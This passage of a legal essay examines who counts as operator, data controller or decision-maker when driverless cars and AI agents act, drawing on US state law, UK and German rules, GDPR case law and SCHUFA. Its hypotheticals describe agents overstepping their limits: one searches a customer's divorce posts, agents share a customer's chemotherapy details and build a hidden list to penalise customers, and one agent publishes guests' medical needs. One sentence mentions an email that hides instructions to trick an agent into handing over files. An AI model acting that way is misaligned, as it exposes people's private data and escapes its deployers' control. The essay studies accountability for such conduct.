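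The agency kept the function condition and gave up the status condition, but it read other words more strictly. One brake standard requires a "foot control", and NHTSA held that an interpretation could not override that plain language, so Google would need an exemption or a change to the rule. "Occupant" and "seated" are about as plain as "foot", but NHTSA seems to have read them more loosely because it could not apply dozens of other provisions without first identifying a driver.

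Identifying the system as the driver helped Google less than the headlines suggested. If the system is the driver, mirrors and warning lights must inform the system, and the agency had no test for whether they did. The rule on windscreen wipers relies on measurements from the driver's seat, which software does not have. The agency therefore could not accept that the car complied with many of the provisions for which it had agreed to treat the system as the driver. It also limited the letter to the facts Google had described and kept the right to change or revoke it.

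The letter imposed no duty on the computer. The standards bind manufacturers, who must certify their own vehicles, and they use "driver" mostly to specify where equipment goes. Anthony Foxx, then US Transportation Secretary, called the interpretation significant in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016), but added that "the burden remains on self-driving car manufacturers" to prove their vehicles safe. The letter is therefore a precedent for letting a machine meet a condition defined by function when the legal consequences fall on someone else anyway, but a poor one for rules that make the driver liable.

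### Three states, three operators

In the United States, those rules are mainly state law. State traffic codes require operators to hold a licence and obey the signs, and punish those who don't. Legislatures that wanted driverless cars on their roads had to decide who would count as the operator.

| State | Operative words | Who becomes the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | "the automated driving system, when engaged, shall be deemed to be the operator" | The driving system |
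| Texas (2017 statute) | "the owner of the automated driving system is considered the operator" | The system's owner |
| Georgia | a person who "causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move or travel" | Whoever sets the vehicle going |

Florida's law uses a deeming clause, which treats something as true whether or not it is. Treating the driving system as the operator removes the objection that a driverless car is illegal because it has no operator. But it doesn't supply anyone who can be penalised, because the system has no money to pay a fine and no licence to lose. Michigan has a similar clause, but manufacturers that run certain on-demand fleets there also assume liability for incidents in which the system is at fault.

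Texas law separates the operator's duty to obey traffic law from the licence requirement. The owner of the driving system is the operator for the purpose of complying with traffic law, even if absent from the car, and a second clause treats the system itself as licensed. This is neater than Florida's solution, but "owner of the system" could become hard to apply once private individuals buy such cars, because a buyer may own the car while the manufacturer only licenses the software to them. Robotaxi fleets avoid this problem because the company normally owns or controls both.

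Georgia's legislature kept a person in the role of operator by defining the term to include someone who causes the car to travel, as well as someone who drives it. But several parties might cause a robotaxi to move, including the passenger who orders the ride and the company that dispatches the car. The wording alone doesn't rule out fining the passenger for an illegal turn, though that would be odd.

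### New roles in Britain and Germany

The UK Parliament instead divided the driver's responsibilities among new roles in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Before a vehicle may use its self-driving features on the road, the government must authorise it, and a company must take on the role of *authorised self-driving entity*. This company, which will often be the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for the vehicle continuing to drive safely and lawfully. It must be of good repute and have the money to meet its obligations, a much stricter requirement than being a legal person.

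The *user-in-charge* is a person who sits in the vehicle and could take control but is not doing so. The Act gives this person immunity from offences that arise from how the vehicle drives itself. They keep a driver's other responsibilities, such as insurance, and lose the immunity if they fail to take over in time after the vehicle properly signals them to. A *licensed operator* must oversee any journey a vehicle makes without a user-in-charge. The British "operator" is therefore a company that oversees journeys and deals with problems such as breakdowns, but need not do any driving. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

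Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to create the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervision, a role held by a natural person who must be able to switch the vehicle off during operation. When the vehicle cannot resolve a situation within its limits, it proposes a manoeuvre and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor doesn't have to watch every vehicle continuously. The vehicle's keeper, roughly the person who runs it on their own account, must ensure that someone does this job. Keepers were already strictly liable for most injuries and damage that a vehicle causes in operation, and they remain so whether or not there is a driver.

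An AI agent that asks a person to confirm a payment works rather like the German car. In a chain of agents, a second machine that approved the first machine's proposals would not satisfy the German rule, because the supervisor must be human. California's 2026 rules for driverless cars draw a related distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a remote driver as someone who performs some or all of the driving in real time, and a remote assistant as someone who gives the car information, advice or revised goals but does not drive it. By that standard, most managers who supervise AI agents are remote assistants.

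### A ticket with nobody to receive it

On Saturday 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after it made an illegal U-turn with nobody in the driver's seat. The officers could not issue a ticket because state law required tickets for moving violations to go to drivers or operators, and the department remarked that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", according to Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* (2025). Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025) reports that the police had to contact the company instead.

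California already had a definition that might have closed this apparent accountability gap. Its Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". The code's definition of a person includes corporations, so one could argue that Waymo was the operator all along. Procedure was a separate obstacle, since an officer ordinarily hands the ticket to a human being who signs a promise to appear in court. The definition is of limited use if enforcement forms and practices depend on someone being in the car.

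Parking tickets never had this problem, because they can be issued against the vehicle's registration. Waymo was therefore easy to penalise for illegal parking, even though it was hard to penalise for illegal turns. Its cars in San Francisco received 589 parking tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines since January 2025 came to nearly $1 million.

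California's legislature had passed its answer, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024. Phil Ting, its author, said that it would treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel", in a statement that Piedmont Exedra quotes. The law creates a document called a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which an officer issues to the manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

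1. An officer who sees an alleged traffic violation can speak to the car's remote staff and tell them that a notice is coming.
2. The officer leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the notice goes to the company's address.
3. The manufacturer passes the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as a danger to others.
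4. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

The DMV calls the remote worker the "remote operator" in its memo, but the notice goes to the manufacturer, so even here the person called the operator is not the one held responsible for the driving.

Ting's comparison with a human driver is weak. A human who makes an illegal U-turn pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence. According to the California State Assembly's committee paper, the notices carry no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with them. The police need not send the DMV a copy and have no clear way to check that a notice arrived, so the scheme relies on the manufacturer to report itself. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752* (Public.Law), a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it. San Francisco's transport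 agency, SFMTA, had anticipated some of these problems in its comments on the draft rules. It asked the state to make a notice as easy to issue as a ticket to a human, and warned that the draft form raised many questions for officers.

### California's scheme since July 2026

The committee paper dates the notices from 1 January 2026, but the California DMV's memo took effect on 1 July, and the Miami Herald (2026) also gives July. July is more plausible because the statute could not operate until the DMV had issued its regulations, which it finalised on 28 April. There seems to be no public count of the notices issued since then.

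In the clearest enforcement so far, the DMV used its power over the permit to bar Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Paoletto also reports an incident involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280, where video showed a Waymo trying to pass officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt near the construction site and there were no collisions. It is not clear whether any notice of noncompliance contributed to the decision.

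Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV acted by modifying Waymo's deployment permit. Until April it could only suspend or revoke a permit altogether. When cars from a rival company, Cruise, blocked emergency crews in 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, according to the California State Assembly. The new rules let it limit the number of cars, the hours, the area or the type of road. Nobody had to establish who was operating the cars in November, because Waymo held the permit.

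### What carries over to software agents

Vehicle law found answers largely because cars have physical features and legal requirements that software lacks. A car has a number plate that can be traced to a registered owner. It carries compulsory insurance, so there is money for a victim even while liability is in dispute. It is in one place at a time, where an officer can see what it does and stop it. In California, nobody may deploy an autonomous vehicle on public roads until the California DMV has approved the manufacturer's application, so the regulator knows the responsible company before anything goes wrong.

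An AI agent usually has none of these. A business can start a thousand copies of an agent and delete them the same day. The AI Act will require providers to register many high-risk systems in an EU database, but each entry describes a product, not its individual running copies. The Commission recommends that agents disclose whom they act for, which is something like a number plate, except that the agent's own provider designs and adds it.

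The larger difference may be that bystanders can see an illegal U-turn, whereas a rejected job applicant has no way to see the criteria behind the decision or compare them with those applied to the other 399 applicants. California's reliance on self-reporting is tolerable, if not ideal, because an officer has at least witnessed the violation and written it down. A similar duty for agents would depend on the company to notice the breach as well as report it.

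A robotaxi company typically controls the software, the fleet and the remote staff, so a law usually reaches the same firm whichever of these it uses to define the operator. With an AI agent, control is often split between firms. Under a rule copied from Texas, the operator would be the software's owner, while under one copied from Georgia it would be the customer who started the agent.

The practice of naming an answerable party in advance does transfer to AI agents. The British scheme does this for driving and the German one for supervision, and neither depends on working out afterwards who "really" drove. Lawmakers could do the same for some agents, for instance by requiring a named and insured company behind any agent that can make payments. They would need to limit the requirement to uses that justify the cost, since it would be unreasonable to license every office assistant as if it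 were a taxi fleet. They could also follow the cheaper method used for the parking tickets and penalize whoever holds the account or registration, regardless of who acted.

### Who operates the recruiting agent?

Who counts as the operator depends a good deal on the definition. The vehicle rules don't govern software, but applying their wording to it by analogy shows how much their definitions differ.

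| Definition | Operator of the recruiting agent |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(8) | The vendor as provider and the retailer as deployer |
| Anthropic's usage | The vendor, if it reaches the model through a programming interface |
| Parliament's front-end operator | The retailer |
| Parliament's back-end operator | The vendor, and perhaps the model company |
| Florida's wording | The agent |
| Texas's wording | The vendor, if it owns the software |
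| Georgia's wording | The manager or the retailer |

The retailer easily meets Parliament's definition of a front-end operator. It chose the agent, connected it to its records, let it reject people without human review and benefited from any time the agent saved. The manager also had some control, but the retailer got most of the benefit.

The vendor is a back-end operator if it hosts the agent and keeps updating it. The model company may be one too, if it serves the model continuously and so can change how the agent behaves from week to week. If it had released the model once for anyone to download and done nothing since, it would not meet the requirement of acting "on a continuous basis". These results seem sensible because the companies that count as operators are the ones that could still have prevented the harm.

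The definitions become too loose when applied to the background-check firm. The firm's report was part of the recruiting agent's input, and the firm earned a fee, so it arguably influenced the agent's operation and benefited from it. That would make it a front-end operator of a system it had never seen. If the definitions are read literally, even an applicant who sends in a CV determines some of the input. A court would surely not read them that broadly, but it would have to set the limit itself.

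If the retailer were an operator under the draft, it could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence. The ordinary fault-based rules would require it to prove that it took care, including by monitoring the agent's activities. A manager who saw only the 30 successful candidates would struggle to show that. It is impossible to tell whether the stricter high-risk rules would apply, because Parliament left the list of high-risk systems blank. The draft's recitals mention biased recruitment decisions as a severe harm, but their examples of high risk are closer to a machine that endangers strangers in a public place.

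However "operator" is defined, the 370 applicants would struggle to show harm that the draft covered. It covered death, injury and property damage, but other harm only if it was significant and led to a verifiable economic loss. An applicant with 399 rivals would find it hard to prove that the rejection cost them a salary. The draft did not affect claims under anti-discrimination law, which would probably have been the better route for most of the applicants.

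## Who is the "controller" when an AI agent chooses how to use personal data?

The GDPR has applied across the EU since May 2018 and places most of its duties on the controller of personal data. The controller needs a lawful ground for using the data, must tell people about the use and answer their requests for copies or corrections. It can also face fines and compensation claims. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and "processing" covers almost anything done with it, from collecting to deleting. An AI agent that reads a company's email and passes files to other services is therefore processing personal data much of the time it runs, and often picks the data and the recipients itself.

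### The words of Article 4(7)

Under Article 4(7) of the GDPR, a controller must be a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body, as a deployer must be under the AI Act. It must also determine the purposes and means of the processing, "alone or jointly with others". A processor, under Article 4(8), must be the same kind of person or body but acts only on the controller's behalf, as a payroll firm does for an employer.

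The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020) that a controller must decide both the purposes of the processing (the "why") and the means (the "how"). It doesn't need access to the data to be a controller.

Sometimes a law names the controller. Otherwise, regulators look at who actually decided why and how to use the data. A contract can help to identify the controller but doesn't settle the question. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller regardless of the contract, according to *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors*, the law firm Bird & Bird's summary of the 2020 draft.

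"Jointly with others" means one operation can have several controllers. Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree on who performs which duties, but the people whose data they hold can exercise their rights against any of them.

### Essential and non-essential means

The EDPB lets processors make some decisions about the "how", which it calls "non-essential means". These are practical matters such as the type of hardware or software and the security measures. If every decision about the "how" made a company a controller, a payroll firm would become one by choosing its own software. Mayer Brown (2020), another law firm, lists the essential means, which only a controller may decide: which data to process, whose data to process, how long to process it and who has access to it.

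Most of the choices that make an agent useful fall on the essential side.

| An agent's choice | What it settles | Kind of means |
|---|---|---|
| To search applicants' social media as well as their CVs | Which data | Essential |
| To look up an applicant's former colleagues | Whose data | Essential |
| To send a file to an outside translation service | Who has access | Essential |
| To remember a customer's illness for next time | How long | Essential |
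| To store its notes in one file format and not another | Which software | Non-essential |

Even the choice of software matters more than it did in 2020, because an agent that switches to a language model running on another company's servers also chooses a new recipient for any data it sends there.

A human contractor who made the first four choices without asking would be close to becoming a controller. An agent can't become one, for reasons the Tyrol case below makes clearer. So either nobody determined these means, or the company determined them by letting the agent choose. The second answer is right only if "determines" covers setting the limits within which something else makes the detailed choices.

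### How little control is enough

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Wirtschaftsakademie*, *Jehovan todistajat* and *Fashion ID* that organisations with quite a small part in the processing were controllers. The court was interpreting the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive with almost the same definition of "controller".

In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, 2018), a German education company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. The company never saw the underlying data and couldn't change how Facebook collected it. The Court still held that the company was a joint controller, because it had given Facebook the opportunity to place the cookies and could set criteria for the statistics, such as the audience it wanted to reach. The Court added that joint controllers don't necessarily bear equal responsibility,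 and that merely using a social network doesn't make someone a controller.

*Jehovan todistajat* (C-25/17, 2018) is closer to the situation of a company with an agent. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland went door to door and took notes on the people they met, including their beliefs and family circumstances, to help with later visits. Each preacher chose what to write down. The religious community organised and encouraged the preaching, for example by dividing areas among the preachers, and knew in general terms that its members took notes. The Court held that this could make the community a joint controller with the preachers, even if it had no access to the notes and had never given written instructions about them.

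A company that gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the data has organised processing for its own ends, much as the community did. Unlike the preachers, an agent isn't a person and can't share the role of controller, so the company may hold it alone. The judgment is less helpful where a company doesn't know that its agent collects a certain kind of data, because the Court relied partly on the community's general knowledge that its preachers were collecting data.

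*Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019) limited the scope of joint controllership. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it or had an account. The shop was a joint controller for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. One therefore has to ask who the controller is for each operation separately, an approach that suits agents because their work consists of many small steps.

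The most recent of these cases is *NVSC* (C-683/21, 2023). Early in the pandemic, Lithuania's public health centre chose a company to develop a contact-monitoring app. The centre's staff advised on matters such as which questions the app should include. The company released the app, but the centre never signed a contract or acquired it, for lack of money. When the data protection regulator fined the centre €12,000, the centre argued that the company was the controller. The Court held that an organisation in this position can be a controller even if it processed no data itself and never agreed to the app's public release, unless it expressly objected beforehand.

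In each of these cases, the Court asked whether someone influenced the processing and had a reason to do so, not who took the individual steps. None of the cases involved a machine that made its own choices, but a business that deploys an agent usually has both the influence and the reason. The main objection to this case law is that it spreads responsibility too widely, because it can reach people who could do little to change the processing. That objection is weaker for such a business, because it can normally restrict the agent's access or switch it off.

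### A controller that is not a legal person

The Court's judgment of 27 February 2025 (C-638/23) seems at first to support treating an AI agent as a controller. It concerned the Office of the Tyrolean Government, an administrative body that serves the government of the Austrian province of Tyrol. The Office has neither legal personality nor legal capacity of its own, but Tyrolean law named it as a controller. During the pandemic, it used vaccination records to send reminder letters to adults who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine, and one recipient complained.

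The Court accepted this on two conditions. The Office had to be able, under national law, to fulfil a controller's obligations towards the people whose data it used. That law also had to determine, at least implicitly, the extent of the processing the Office was responsible for. The words "agency or other body" in the GDPR therefore cover more than legal persons. The AI Act has a similar list, but its recitals treat the bodies on it as examples of persons.

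An AI agent still doesn't qualify as a controller. The Office was a controller because a law named it as one, and no law does that for an agent. The Office also consists of officials, who can answer a regulator's letter and carry out an order. An agent might well compile a reply to a request for data faster than an official, but it owns nothing from which to pay compensation, and nobody can sue or fine it. If it ignored an order, the regulator would have to turn to whoever runs it.

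A legislature could try to designate an AI agent as a controller, and the judgment doesn't expressly forbid that. But the legislature would first have to give the agent some legal means of meeting a controller's obligations, which would amount to granting it much of legal personality. An agent-run company of the kind proposed in Argentina could more easily be a controller because it would be a legal person.

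### What regulators have said about agents

The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide from Spain's data protection regulator, is the most detailed official treatment so far. It classifies AI agents as means of processing, so they are part of the "how" that the controller determines under Article 4(7). An agent's level of autonomy is also "a design decision of the controller", who can let the agent only propose actions, act with approval, or act while a human observes.

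Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, a law firm's blog post, sums up the guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD). According to the post, the agent may carry out the operations, but the law attributes them to whoever deploys it and determines the purposes and essential means. The AEPD makes this point less directly, with an example in which an agent notices a trip in an employee's diary, compares hotels, checks the weather and buys the tickets. It advises the company to work out the data protection roles as if it had given the job to an office assistant or a travel agency.

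The comparison cuts through a good deal of mystification. It also yields quite specific answers about the outside services that an agent calls:

- A service that supplies opening hours or share prices, and can't link the request to a person, has no role under the GDPR.
- A service that receives personal data to do part of the company's task, such as a hosted language model, is a processor.
- An organisation that receives or supplies personal data for its own business is usually a separate controller. The AEPD's example is a clinic's agent that sends treatment details to a patient's insurer.
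- A company that supplies the whole agent as a service is a processor, like the travel agency.

The comparison works less well when something goes wrong. A travel agency that sells its customers' itineraries becomes a controller, and so does an assistant who copies them for private use. When an AI agent does something similar, there is no second party to become the controller. The AEPD recognises that agents can add new purposes, give consent on a user's behalf and create relationships with new controllers. It responds with precautions, such as lists of approved services and a record of every data flow that identifies each third party's role. It also warns companies against blaming a failure entirely on the person who supervised the agent.

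The UK regulator, the ICO, reached a similar position in January 2026, although it describes its Tech Futures reports as early thinking, not guidance or formal regulatory expectations. The main legal chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, states that agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities", even if organisations try to blame them for errors. Developers and deployers may lack full control over what an agent does, but they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

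Developers and deployers both make such decisions, so this doesn't identify the controller. The ICO says only that it will be "essential to identify one or more data controllers". It also expects that future agents may seek out new personal data, or reuse old data, in ways nobody anticipated. A company might respond by defining its purposes broadly enough to cover anything the agent could do, but the ICO warns against this.

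The EDPB does not appear to have published anything specifically on agents by early December 2026. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft about collecting online data to train models, calls for a case-by-case analysis of who is a controller or processor. That approach is flexible, but it offers little help to a company that wants to know its role before it switches on an agent.

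### A vendor's agent that exceeds its instructions

Suppose a shop rents a customer service agent that runs on the vendor's servers. The contract makes the vendor a processor and allows it to use only order records. When the agent can't resolve a complaint from those records, it searches the web for the customer. It finds her posts about a divorce and uses them to decide how much to refund her.

A processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions (Article 28(3)). If it breaks the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing, it counts as a controller for that processing (Article 28(10)). Article 28(10) would plainly apply if the vendor had designed the agent to collect such posts for its own product.

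In this example the vendor had no such aim. The agent was still pursuing the shop's purpose, settling a complaint, and erred only in its choice of data. Read literally, Article 28(10) doesn't cover that error, because the vendor didn't determine any purpose. According to Bird & Bird's summary, a processor becomes a controller by deciding on the purpose, which supports this reading.

In *NVSC*, the Court said that a controller is generally answerable for what its processor does on its behalf, with three exceptions. These are when the processor acts for its own purposes, when it acts in a way incompatible with the framework the controller set, and when it acts in a way the controller could not reasonably be thought to have consented to. In each case, the Court said, Article 28(10) makes the processor the controller. The divorce search fits the second exception and probably the third, so the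 vendor would answer for it as a controller, even though no human at the vendor chose to run it.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on how precise the instructions were. If a shop limited the agent to order records and the agent used other data, the shop can show that the agent broke its framework. But almost nothing an agent does will be incompatible with an instruction to "keep customers happy", so a shop that gave only that instruction remains the controller. This gives shops a good reason to write narrow instructions and vendors a reason to prefer vague ones, a preference regulators should probably watch for.

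The vendor also has a problem if the agent brings in other services, because Article 28(2) requires a processor to get the controller's written authorisation before engaging another processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about each addition and give it a chance to object. An agent that signs up to a transcription service in the middle of a call does neither, unless the vendor has restricted it to an approved list. Article 28(4) also makes the vendor fully liable to the shop if the new service fails to meet its obligations.

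If the shop runs the agent on its own computers and the vendor never handles the data, Article 28 doesn't apply to the vendor. The shop is then the only possible controller, even if bad design caused the search.

### Two agents that share what nobody planned to share

Agents increasingly deal with other companies' agents. The ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* describes a possible future in which a person's shopping agent negotiates with a retailer's sales agent, and such exchanges of personal data are common.

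Imagine that a furniture shop's agent arranges a delivery with a courier's agent. To explain why Tuesday won't work, the shop's agent mentions that the customer has chemotherapy that day, which it read in one of her emails. The courier's agent saves this in its customer file. Neither company wanted the courier to have this information.

*Fashion ID* suggests treating the steps separately. The shop is the controller for disclosing the information, and the courier for recording and keeping it. A controller determines the purposes and means of an activity, here delivering furniture, and remains responsible for mistakes in carrying it out, even if it never decided to disclose or record this particular information. The GDPR's rules on data breaches expressly cover accidental disclosure, and they would make little sense if a controller had to intend each disclosure. If a human clerk at the shop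 had mentioned the chemotherapy on the telephone, the shop would clearly be the controller for that disclosure.

Whether the two companies are joint controllers is less clear. *NVSC* established that joint control doesn't need a formal agreement or even a common decision, as long as the parties' decisions complement each other and each has a tangible effect on the purposes and means of the processing. Both companies decided to let their agents negotiate freely, but those decisions converged on delivering a sofa and hardly on sharing medical details. The case for joint control would be much stronger if the companies had built a common channel and agreed on what could pass through it. Joint control would benefit the customer, because she could take her request to either company without finding out which agent did what.

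A single mistake is easier to assess than a practice that agents develop over time. Suppose that over several months the two agents build a shared list of customers who tend to miss deliveries, and start offering them worse time slots. Neither company asked for the list or knows about it. This looks like a new activity rather than a mistake in an existing one, and the companies lack the general knowledge that the Court found in *Jehovan todistajat*. A regulator would probably still treat both companies as controllers, because they set up the agents, benefited from the list and had a duty to know what their systems did with personal data. No court appears to have decided such a case.

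A criminal might also hide instructions in an email to trick an agent into handing over files. The criminal then determines why and how to use the stolen data and is the controller for that use. If the company that ran the agent secured the data badly, it remains responsible for that failure.

### A private person's assistant

The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", under Article 2(2)(c). Someone who keeps friends' birthdays in a diary isn't a controller with legal duties, and nothing suggests that this changes when an AI assistant keeps the diary. The AI Act's definition of a deployer has a similar exclusion.

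The Court has read the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (C-101/01, 2003), a church volunteer in Sweden put details about her colleagues on a website, including one colleague's foot injury. The exemption didn't protect her because anyone on the internet could read the page. In *Ryneš* (C-212/13, 2014), the exemption didn't protect a Czech homeowner because his security camera also filmed the public street.

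An agent can take its user outside the household exemption on its own. Suppose a man asks his agent to organise a surprise party. It reads his messages to see who gets on with whom, which is probably still a household matter, and then posts the guest list with everyone's dietary and medical needs on a public events page. The posting resembles the one in *Lindqvist*, so he may have become a controller through a step he didn't choose. The case law on companies suggests that he determined the means by letting the agent publish. It seems harsh to apply that reasoning to someone who clicked "allow" on his phone, and a regulator might well focus on the company that designed the permissions.

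The AEPD left domestic use out of its February guide, but on 27 October 2026 it published ten recommendations for people who use AI assistants. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) reports the AEPD's warning that users may be responsible for actions they authorised, and that their authorisation doesn't cover other people's data. Data about clients or patients remains the employer's responsibility, and the AEPD tells employees not to connect work email to a personal AI account. An employee who does so loses the household exemption, at least for the work messages.

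The company behind the assistant can't rely on the household exemption. Under Recital 18, the GDPR applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal or household processing. If the company uses the messages for its own ends, it is a controller. Several technology companies had planned to do this by training models on private messages that agents or similar tools had accessed, but they dropped the plan after Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026). The Commission stressed that people who write to an assistant's user probably don't know the assistant exists. It did not discuss who the controller is when the agent only does what its user asked.

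If an assistant's user has no duties under the GDPR and the company running the assistant only follows the user's instructions, the company looks like a processor. A friend of the user who wants to know what the assistant has stored about her may then find no controller to ask. In practice, most companies that run assistants decide how the assistant's memory works and how long it lasts. These are essential means, so there is a good argument that the companies are controllers for at least that part. The argument fails if the assistant runs entirely on the user's own device and sends nothing to its maker. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA* recommends such assistants to users to protect their privacy, although they can leave the user's friends with nobody to complain to.

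### Who controls the applicants' data?

The retailer in the recruiting example is the controller. Its purpose was to fill a vacancy, and it decided to do so by letting an agent read 400 CVs. The EDPB regards some processing as naturally attached to a role, such as an employer's processing of data about its employees, and recruitment is closely related. The agent chose the screening criteria, which determined which facts about each applicant counted. On the reasoning in *Jehovan todistajat*, the retailer determined this too, because it organised the screening for its own benefit and left the details to the agent.

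The manager is not a separate controller, having acted for the retailer, but would become one by keeping the CVs for some private project.

The vendor is a processor if it hosts the agent. It could become a controller if the agent went beyond what the retailer had asked for, but the instruction to "fill the vacancy by Friday" ruled out very little, so the retailer would have to point to limits in its contract or in the agent's settings. If the vendor also uses the CVs to improve its product for other customers, it is a controller for that use. The model company is likewise a controller for training if it trains its models on the CVs. If it receives the CVs but doesn't train on them, it is a further processor.

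The background-check firm could be a processor or a controller. If it searches only the sources the retailer specifies and returns the results, it is a processor. If it draws on its own database and decides what to include, it is more likely a controller in its own right, and the applicants can ask it directly what it holds on them. Either way, the retailer is responsible for sending the applicants' details to the firm, even if the agent found the firm on its own.

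Regulators already apply these rules to recruitment. *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026), published by the AEPD on 23 September 2026, says the agency sent a company a warning about the possible introduction of an AI tool for screening CVs. The 370 rejected applicants don't have to wait for the AI Act's high-risk rules in December 2027 to ask the retailer for a copy of their data, including the agent's scores. The retailer can't refuse on the ground that the agent did the scoring. Whether the applicants can also challenge the rejection as an automated decision depends on Article 22, which uses a different word, "decision".

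## Which step of an AI agent's work is the "decision" that automated-decision law regulates?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that machines make about people without meaningful human involvement. Unlike the definitions of deployer and controller, which depend on what someone did, it applies because no person made the decision. An agent's autonomy therefore makes Article 22 relevant, while making most other rules harder to apply. But an agent takes many steps to reach a result, and anyone who relies on Article 22 has to know which step was the decision and which company is responsible for it.

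### Three conditions and three exceptions

The leading judgment, which Noguera reprints in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, divides Article 22(1) into three conditions. There must be a "decision", it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing can include profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict such things as a person's health, reliability or performance at work. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its Recital 71 gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

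Much of what agents do falls outside these conditions. The AEPD, the Spanish regulator, gives the example of an agent that selects news for a company's employees based on their declared interests. It says an effect is significant only if the decision could considerably change someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, affect them for a long time, or, in extreme cases, exclude or discriminate against them.

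Article 22(1) is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to object before it applies. A controller may make such a decision only if one of these is true:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

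If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The controller must also tell people that it makes decisions this way and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

### SCHUFA and the fear of a loophole

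A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who share certain characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase the parts she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the contractual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

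SCHUFA's argument has some force in ordinary language, because a score is a number that somebody else has to act on. According to Noguera, a bank employee took the final decision, and companies had generally assumed that Article 22 did not apply to them if a human was involved at the last stage.

The Court saw a loophole in treating the score as only preparation for the bank's decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would have decided nothing. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Both companies could follow the rules without OQ learning how the score was calculated.

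On 7 December 2023 the Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. For evidence of that reliance, the Court accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding that the bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. SCHUFA therefore needed its own exception, and the Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one.

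Under the judgment, an AI agent's intermediate output counts as a decision if it largely determines what happens next, even if nobody would call it a decision. Public law can be stricter about what counts. In the Australian case *Pintarich*, the court required a mental process, which the Court of Justice did not.

### A duty on the party that doesn't decide

In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing, two lawyers at Bird & Bird, object that the Court built its ruling on a "questionable premise". They say credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to decide on the score alone. They also think commentators have overstated the ruling's reach, since it covers only outputs that carry heavy weight.

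A contract term is weak evidence of what lenders do, and the Wiesbaden court had made findings about what they do. The objection is stronger from the scorer's position, because whether SCHUFA has made a "decision" depends on how another company treats a score after SCHUFA has sent it. The same score might be a decision at one bank and only an input at another, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it.

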